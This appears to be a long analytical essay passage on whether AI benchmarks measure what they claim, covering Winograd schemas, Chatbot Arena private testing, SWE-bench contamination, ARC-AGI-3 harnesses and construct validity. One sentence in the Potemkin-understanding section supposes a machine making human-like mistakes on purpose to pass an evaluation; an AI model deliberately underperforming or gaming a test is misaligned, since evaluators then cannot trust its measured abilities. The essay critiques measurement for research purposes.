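A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, like the pair about the parade permit that Dennett used. In Levesque's best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. The question is what is too large, and the answer is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. People usually get this right without noticing the ambiguity, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

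The rules excluded some easy shortcuts. Test writers couldn't use a sentence in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also couldn't ask whether a racing car or a school bus was going fast, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test used only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a program that always chose the nearest noun would be right about half the time, the same as guessing.

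People score about 95% on Winograd schemas. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun questions. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat chance on the original collection of schemas until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's reached 90.1% that November. Both teams took a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on similar pronoun questions.

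Faulty questions explain some of this progress. Researchers who checked 273 of the sentences found 37 that a program could answer from simple associations. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and "it" has to be repaired. A program can pick the roof because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. A program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, almost exactly the 2018 result. But these associations can't explain the 90% in 2019, because a system that got all 37 right would still need to answer about 89% of the other 236 correctly.

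Another team attributed high scores to lenient scoring, remaining flaws in the questions and knowledge the models had picked up from their training text. Scores dropped significantly when the team corrected for these. Models that chose the right noun often failed to give the right explanation or even recognize it.

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense. They think its designers wrongly assumed that a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do. A person who knows why the trophy doesn't fit can also use that knowledge to pack a suitcase or to follow a film in which someone packs one, whereas a model with extra training on pronouns might use its knowledge only to choose between two nouns.

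Several people had predicted this. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem and learn nothing about understanding. Two months later, the computer scientist Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

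The challenge was also too small to represent common sense as a whole. Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, and the standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences. Only one schema involves reasoning about what people know about each other's beliefs.

Still, Kocijan and colleagues judged only what a high score proved, and they were considering models from 2022 or earlier. Later models may have plenty of common sense, but we can't find out from a test on which a much weaker model had already scored 90%.

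### Letting the public vote

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, brought back human judges and open conversation. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Neither model pretends to be a person. New questions arrive every day, so developers have, at least in principle, no fixed list to prepare for.

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that:

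P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* ÷ (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

It reports the strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million of these contests and found that a few companies were testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as inside knowledge.

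When a company enters several versions of a model, part of the best one's score is usually luck, as it is for the winner of a chatbot contest. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error imply that chance typically moves such a score by about 10 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies, the best would on average score about 20 points above the model's true score.

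LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that can choose which result to publish will pick the copy that happened to score higher.

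LMArena's better answer is that voting continues after a model's release, so luck affects the score less over time. It estimates that 50 private tests inflate a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this inflation falls towards zero as more votes come in. It also promised that if the model's developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

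The operator was right to object to the paper's most striking figure, a gain of about 100 points from private testing. The figure came from a simulation in which the gain depends on how much the versions differ, and Singh and colleagues chose that amount themselves. Their paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

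Luck is only part of the problem, because a company that can privately test dozens of versions will also look for whatever voters like. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operator's first responses on social media ignored this incentive. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. If a gap like that reflects voters' preferences rather than luck, new votes won't remove it.

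LMArena says that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". This is true if the test is meant to measure which model visitors prefer, but if it is meant to measure ability, a version might win votes for reasons other than ability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) warns that voters may favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones.

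Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on the Arena's data. They trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared each with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. They also gave all three MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
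|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed list of questions and a language model as the judge, so the result isn't evidence about the live site. Singh and colleagues had already argued that ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as the Arena does, with a correlation of 98.6%. However, that correlation comes from models that other people had built for other purposes. Someone who appeals to Goodhart's law can't assume that the correlation would hold after training aimed at this kind of question.

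MMLU is also a weak check because few people would expect a short period of extra training to add much general knowledge. New reasoning problems would have been a better test. The experiment does show that a model can get much better at answering Arena-style questions without improving at everything else.

Like the interrogators in San Diego, visitors to the site could ask anything but tended to ask the same things. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of people asked about *Star Trek* and nobody mentioned Chaucer.

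The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the Arena standings for mid-October 2026 in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507. The model in tenth place had 1494, so the leader would be expected to win only about 54% of votes against it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ninth for programming but outside the top ten overall. IT之家 notes that the ranking reflects voters' preferences and isn't an absolute measure of ability. The scores also depend only on comparisons between models, so they are a poor guide to how much the models have improved as a group.

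### Real software repairs

The benchmark SWE-bench tests software repair with 2,294 real problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code to fix the problem, and it succeeds if the changed code passes the project's own automated tests. The result therefore doesn't depend on voters' tastes.

Ofir Press, who helped create SWE-bench, argues that benchmarks should use tasks that people actually do. El Filali and Bedar agree, and contrast SWE-bench with puzzles that resemble IQ tests. SWE-bench tests bug fixing, which programmers do every day, so a model that can do it is useful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. The test is also closer to the ability it is meant to measure than pronoun resolution was to common sense.

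Developers mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. The best systems reached about 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

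Some of the tests rejected code that worked. For example, a test might require a function name that isn't in the problem report, so a programmer who fixes the bug but picks another name will fail. Such false fails have nothing to do with unfamiliar ways of thinking.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that problems or their solutions had got into the models' training data. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up. The projects and their fixes had been on the public internet, where companies that collect training text could copy them.

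Contamination and faulty tests can make each other worse. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed problems by honest work, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A model that had memorized the official solutions would use the expected function names and pass anyway, so a higher score near the top of the scale might reflect memory instead of skill. This is the worst case, since an honest programmer could probably pass some of the flawed problems.

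The audit may also have missed tests that accept broken code. It looked at problems that a strong model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. Finding tests that are too lenient would require examining the problems that models pass.

SWE-bench Pro includes commercial code that isn't publicly available, in an attempt to reduce contamination. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But the designers also made the new tasks longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so these two figures don't show how much of the gap is due to contamination.

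Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they use the audit to dismiss high scores as evidence against this claim. The audit justifies distrust of the 80% figure, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't repair software. Even 23% on long tasks, some of them in unpublished code, is hard to explain by memory alone, and faulty tests on the older benchmark marked some correct solutions as failures.

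Developers have since moved on to other tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared its models' programming on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the company Cognition, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). There is less to memorise when a benchmark is new, but it will still need an audit.

### Games without instructions

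ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to make preparation useless. It consists of small, unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of the games. It also compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the median for people who completed it, so a machine that finds the answer after thousands of random moves doesn't get full credit.

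Press recommends making new benchmarks hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%, so that the benchmarks stay useful as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 met this standard at its release, when the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that passes a model the task and manages its memory and tools) and 99.9% with another.

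ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The foundation ran Astra in both, at several settings for how much it reasons before it acts:

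| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort at "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from remembering what had already happened in the game.

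The model was the same in every run, so the gap can't come from a difference in what it had learned before the test. The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's score in the imitation game also left the model itself unchanged. But that prompt specified what sort of behaviour would win, whereas the adapter contains no hints about the games and only prevents the model from losing what it has already worked out. Human players kept their memories between moves, so the runs with the adapter are arguably the fairer comparison with people.

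ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. It allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. That seems reasonable, since people can solve long problems with a notebook. But managing with notes is a different ability from working out the rules of a game, and the 62.7% figure reflects both.

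The harness also accounts for some of the very low scores of earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game when the company preserved its reasoning and condensed its conversations. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

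Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it did so too. The proper comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement under the same conditions.

Astra's efficiency and its notes suggest that it worked out the games rather than finishing them by luck. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra also recorded rules, positions and planned sequences of moves in a compact notation that it devised for each game.

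The comparison of actions only roughly compares how fast people and machines learn, because their earlier practice may differ. The human players brought their existing experience of games. Astra might have practised on many similar puzzles during training, but ARC Prize doesn't say in its report whether it did. The scored games were not public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them, but a developer can still train a model for that general type of game.

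Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a team called Tufa Labs won the foundation's own ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. The contest's conditions differed from those of Astra's test, so this doesn't prove that the winner was better, but it does suggest that a team can get a high score with a system built for these puzzles. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score in the same contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

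Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to nearly 100%. This claim deserves more caution because it is a company's account of its own product. ARC Prize also mentions a contestant who found that results on the public games poorly predicted the score on the hidden ones.

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a provider adapter by December 2026, so this version of the test can no longer separate the best models under those conditions. ARC Prize considers Astra's results a major advance but doesn't claim that it is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems outside a computer. The capacity being tested has risen with the score more clearly here than on any other test so far, but that capacity is the ability to learn small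 games.

### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no answer to copy or leak, so solutions to such problems are the hardest results to explain as gaming the test.

Solving an open problem differs from scoring highly on an ordinary mathematics test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Most of these problems have known answers, so leaks or preparation may have raised the score. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, instead contains 68 unsolved problems. Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

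Most mathematicians would probably score zero out of 68, so two is a better result than it would be in an ordinary examination. Success on a test this hard is good evidence of ability, even though failure shows little.

Private retries also do less damage with proofs than on a leaderboard. If a company makes 1,000 attempts at a proof and publishes the one that works, the proof is still correct. But the retries hide how often the model succeeds, so a fixed budget and a complete list of problems are useful. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, as the blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #190*. Such a collection is impressive if the solutions are right, but it gives a success rate only if it includes the failures.

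The solutions also need checking. Many of OpenAI's came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Even a verified proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one intended. A problem that everyone believes is unsolved may also have a solution in a forgotten paper, which a model could have read.

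A solution also shows less about a model when people did more of the work. OpenAI says that Astra "helped" to solve long-standing problems, which could mean anything from finding the central idea to checking a calculation that a mathematician had suggested.

Someone who shares Block's view might object that an unintelligent process can still produce a new answer. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s, by searching systematically through logical steps. Few people concluded that EQP was intelligent. But EQP could only prove theorems of a certain kind, after a person had put the problem into symbols. A language model that can read a problem in English, choose among methods from different fields and explain its proof does much more, though some of its success may also come from trying very many possibilities.

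Unsolved problems can also show that a model failed another test despite having the ability it was meant to measure. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, has solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in every network that stays connected if any single link is cut, some collection of loops uses each link exactly twice. If the proof is sound and mostly the model's own work, anyone who took the 7.8% as a measure of its general ability to solve problems badly underrated it.

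It would be just as risky to infer from the proof that Sol could do everything else a mathematician can. A person who settles a famous conjecture can almost certainly also learn a simple game without instructions or special software to preserve her memory, but Sol mostly couldn't learn such games with the standard harness.

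## How to check whether a score tracks the capacity

A single result, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's proof or its score on the games, can mislead us about what a model can do. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly and so can't compare a test score with the trait itself.

### Predictions that a good test should pass

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to check whether a test measures a *construct*, a property that nobody can measure directly. Researchers define the construct, work out what else should be true if the scores measure it, and then check whether those things are true.

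Suppose researchers write a questionnaire about exam anxiety. If it measures that anxiety, scores should rise as the exam gets closer, and students with high scores should have faster heartbeats in the exam room. Scores shouldn't depend much on vocabulary. If they do, the questionnaire may partly measure whether students know words like "apprehensive".

If a prediction fails, the questionnaire may be poor, but anxiety might also affect the heart less than the researchers assumed, or the heart monitors might be faulty. A successful prediction isn't proof that the questionnaire measures anxiety, since excitement also makes hearts beat faster. Researchers therefore need to test many predictions, preferably including some that would fail if a rival explanation were true.

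Different measures of the same property should agree, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. They should also agree with each other more than with measures of other properties, which is called *discriminant validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates both with mathematics benchmarks. A model that is above average on one should usually be above average on another. But if models' mathematics scores were just as closely related to their scores on history trivia, we would have no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

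### What 445 benchmark articles left out

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks do this kind of work. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out articles that didn't fit the review, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims based on it.

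Nearly every article had a weakness. About 22% didn't define what they were measuring, and 48% of the definitions the others gave were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell whether one model's lead was real or due to chance. Just 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

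At least 27% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain. They illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, so the review shows that readers often have little reason to trust a benchmark, not that most benchmarks are bad.

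Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the property, keep other abilities from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. If they reuse old questions, they should explain the drawbacks. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study their errors, and justify the claim that the test measures something important.

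The review applies these checks to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. GSM8K's designers gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't hide good reasoning. But models did much worse on similar new questions written by other researchers, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they want more evidence that it measures logical reasoning.

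### Estimating capacities from many scores

Any one benchmark may be faulty, so Kearns, who also worked on the review, tries to estimate capacities from many scores at once. Psychologists do this with *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Researchers had already applied it to language models and found one dominant factor behind nearly all the scores. One team named theirs "Artificial General Ability".

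Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, since models with more parameters tend to do better at almost everything. Computer scientists use *scaling laws*, formulas that predict performance from size. One recent version first extracts capacities from a model's benchmark scores, then uses them to predict its other results. But this method doesn't account for errors peculiar to one test, so if a benchmark's confusing instructions lower scores, the method treats those scores as a lack of ability.

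Kearns's model combines the two approaches:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + test-specific error

The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. The loading is how strongly a test depends on a capability, and the error term accounts for quirks such as confusing instructions. Kearns adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and for the way scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as models grow.

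Kearns fitted his model to the scores of 4,395 publicly available language models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions, on topics such as sarcasm, formal logic and tracking swapped objects. Ordinary factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

Kearns's own results don't support very well his conclusion that including size shows the general factor is an illusion. When he adjusted the scores the same way without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The adjustment, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

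He also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict results they hadn't been fitted to. He left out one group of questions, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how scores on the missing group depended on those capabilities. He then predicted the scores of the top 20%, and repeated this for all 19 groups. The average squared error was 1.156 for his method, 1.473 for the recent kind of scaling law, and 3.561 for predictions from size alone.

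The improvement over the recent scaling law was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). His method did better on 12 of the 19 groups, which could easily happen by chance. A single group, about the order of events, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. But both methods beat size alone on all 19 groups, so a model's other scores contain information about its abilities that its size doesn't.

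This is useful evidence of convergent validity, but it doesn't establish what the factors are. Kearns looked at which questions one factor affects most and described it as involving reasoning steps and an intuition for meaning, but another researcher might describe it differently. Also, all the questions were multiple choice, so an ability to eliminate implausible options could raise many scores together and look like a capacity.

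### Clever Hans and other practical checks

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof, and often got them right even when his owner wasn't there. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers. He also kept Hans from seeing the questioner. Under these conditions Hans mostly failed. He had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps.

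Pfungst's controls removed a cue that a horse who could add wouldn't have needed, without making the sums any harder. A researcher can test a language model in a similar way by showing it only the answer options from a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. If it picks the right option much more than 25% of the time, the options themselves contain clues to the answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) notes a growing interest in borrowing such methods from research on animals. The main weakness of these methods is that a researcher has to suspect a cue before she can remove it.

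Altering a question is a simple way to test whether a model depends on the question's familiar form. Kearns cites studies in which scores changed drastically when researchers paraphrased questions or replaced the names in arithmetic problems. Changing a name leaves the arithmetic the same, so it shouldn't affect anyone who understands the problem.

But altering a test may add a new difficulty. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. One team found that language models did at least as well as the average person on such puzzles. Another team shuffled the order of the alphabet, saw the models do worse, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that the shuffled version required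 counting positions in a list, which the models were bad at. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet on the page. A fall in score shows that some part of the change mattered, but finding out which part may take another experiment.

Researchers can also write entirely new questions, as they did for GSM8K. A model can't have memorised these, though it may have practised on thousands of similar ones. If it scores lower on the new questions than on the originals, researchers must check that the new ones aren't harder, for example by giving both sets to people.

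Researchers can look for contamination directly by asking a model to continue a test question from its opening words. Some designers also put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. If a model can reproduce the string, the file was probably in its training data. But a model that can't reproduce it may still have seen the same questions elsewhere, in translation or in a forum discussion. Bean and colleagues also warn that partial answers and closely related material, which a search for exact copies will miss, can contaminate a test.

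| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Altered questions | Dependence on familiar wording | Shortcuts that survive the change |
| New questions | Memorised answers | Heavy practice on the same type of question |
| Contamination tests | Copies of the test in the training data | Paraphrases, translations and related material |
| Agreement with other measures | Success peculiar to one test | Faults that the tests share |
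| Independence from style and length | Rewards for presentation | Irrelevant influences nobody measured |
| Clever Hans controls | A cue that researchers suspect | Cues that nobody has thought of |

These checks mostly look for systems that pass a test without having the capacity it is meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failing a test doesn't prove a capacity is absent, just as passing doesn't prove it is present. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question's wording.

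The same can happen to models. Millière and Rathkopf report an experiment that tested language models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. Researchers asked models which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" was better, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did worse when asked directly. A model can evidently follow a rule of grammar in its own writing and still be bad at answering questions about grammar.

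Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the people get more help with the task than the models do. In one comparison, people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

### Potemkin understanding

Even an uncontaminated test may work for people and fail for machines. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams rely on the assumption that people's misunderstandings follow patterns, which allow an examiner to find them with a few well-chosen questions. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

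*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A *keystone set* is a smallest set of questions for which any person who agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it on everything. A language model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f*\* on a keystone set but not everywhere. The name comes from the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

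The team tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the team asked it to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the verse didn't rhyme as required.

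In a second experiment, models produced examples and non-examples of a concept and later judged them without being told where they came from. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. Such contradictions rule out the possibility that a model has an unusual but consistent idea of the concept. The low rate for o3-mini suggests that the problem isn't inherent in language models.

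A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise a definition they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The post also criticises the doubling of error rates. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, because guessing would get half the answers right, so 0.55 means that the models got about 28% wrong. The post wrongly halves the other two figures as well. The models did fail about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

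The post's best complaint is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They looked at examples of the models' failures and judged that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make those mistakes. That is plausible for an obvious non-rhyme, but less so for classifying Reddit comments by psychological bias, where experts might disagree. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models but still make some mistakes.

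The team checked whether a definition was too easy a keystone by also requiring some correct classifications, which helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that gets 90% of such questions right would get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time, so occasional slips could look like a lack of understanding.

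Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones work for models *if* models can misunderstand concepts in exactly the ways people can. They then say that tests made for people are valid for models *only if* the misunderstandings match. This doesn't follow, because a test only has to catch the mistakes that models actually make. For example, a model might think that every haiku has to mention a frog. No person makes this mistake, but asking the model to define a haiku would expose it.

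The experiment is still good evidence that definitions didn't do this for the models of early 2025. It gives researchers a reason to study how models go wrong before using a test written for people. But human-like errors aren't enough to make a test valid. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a method that judges models of human thought by comparing their errors and response times with people's. Turing's imagined witness, who waits 30 seconds and gets a sum wrong, might do well on both. A machine that makes human mistakes on purpose can pass that comparison whatever its real weaknesses are.

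### Looking at mechanisms as well as behaviour

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* (2024), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that there are hard limits to what we can infer about intelligence from behaviour, even with better tests. He thinks researchers should stop chasing high scores and start uncovering the mechanisms that produce them.

Millière and Charles Rathkopf contrast memorising sums with learning a general method of adding. A test that happened to use only memorised sums couldn't distinguish them. If researchers found the method inside a model, they would have a reason to expect correct answers to sums they hadn't tried. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a general method just because it differs from the one people use.

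Examining a model's internals can also reveal an ability that its score doesn't show. Researchers trained a small model to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. The model developed a general method, but it still scored badly on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its scores improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

A more familiar example resembles the trophy and the suitcase. Someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to work out which it was. The model in the experiment could go over a problem internally any number of times before answering. After a few passes it favored the wrong answer, the jars, but after more passes it favored the glow sticks. Its first answer therefore reflected a limit on the number of passes, and its score would have depended on where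 the tester set that limit.

A sceptic can reply that studying mechanisms can't avoid the problems of judging behaviour, because researchers use a model's behaviour to interpret what happens inside it. They conclude that part of a model does addition because its activity varies with the numbers in a sum, and because changing that activity changes the answer. In the Othello experiments, they could recognise a representation of the board only because they knew which positions went with which moves.

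This is a good argument against replacing behavioural tests, but a weak one against adding to them. Researchers can identify a mechanism from some behaviour and then use it to predict different behaviour. Suppose they work out from short sums how a model carries digits, and find that its method should break down after four carries in a row. If the model gets longer sums wrong in just those cases, they have learned something that the short sums alone didn't show. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to alternate between behavioural experiments and studies of mechanisms in this way over several rounds, using each to correct the other.

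This is harder to apply to intelligence than to addition. We know what a method of adding has to do, so we can recognise an unfamiliar one, but people don't agree on what a mechanism has to do to count as intelligent. Block's argument didn't settle that either. In practice, outsiders also usually can't examine the inside of a company's best model.

### Checking the Turing test

The imitation game is a useful test case for these methods because the experiments have already produced some of the evidence. The first step is to say what the win rate is meant to measure. "Intelligence" is too vague to yield many predictions, and even the more modest target Kaas prefers, a certain kind of intelligence, has to be spelled out. Suppose it is the ability to take in new information during a conversation and use it to solve problems.

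| If the win rate measures this ability | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Interrogators' questions should call for it | Only 12% of the San Diego games tested knowledge or reasoning |
| A capable model should easily beat a keyword program | ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona |
| Machines that do better on related tests should imitate people better | Zhang and colleagues found almost no such relationship |
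| A change of manner should make little difference | A persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate |
| Wins should continue against skilled interrogators | Researchers have hardly tested this |

The first four results are evidence against using win rates from short games to measure this ability. The evidence on related tests is the weakest of the four, because Zhang and colleagues mostly studied older systems, narrow tasks and judges who couldn't ask questions. The persona also changed more than GPT-4.5's manner, since the model had to infer how the character would answer.

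A Clever Hans control could separate style from content. A program or a person could rewrite both witnesses' messages in the same plain style before the interrogator saw them. This would remove slang and typing errors, so the interrogator would have to judge by what the witnesses said. If GPT-4.5 still won as often, style couldn't explain its success. The rewriting would have to preserve the content, because tidying up ELIZA's irrelevant replies would make ELIZA look cleverer than it is.

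Researchers could also test many models and separate the influences statistically. They would need each model's win rate, *W*, its score on new problems that require it to use information from a conversation, *A*, and a rating of how human its style seems, *S*. If *r* is the correlation between two of these, the correlation between winning and ability among models with equally human styles is:

(*r*(*W*,*A*) − *r*(*W*,*S*) × *r*(*S*,*A*)) ÷ √((1 − *r*(*W*,*S*)²) × (1 − *r*(*S*,*A*)²))

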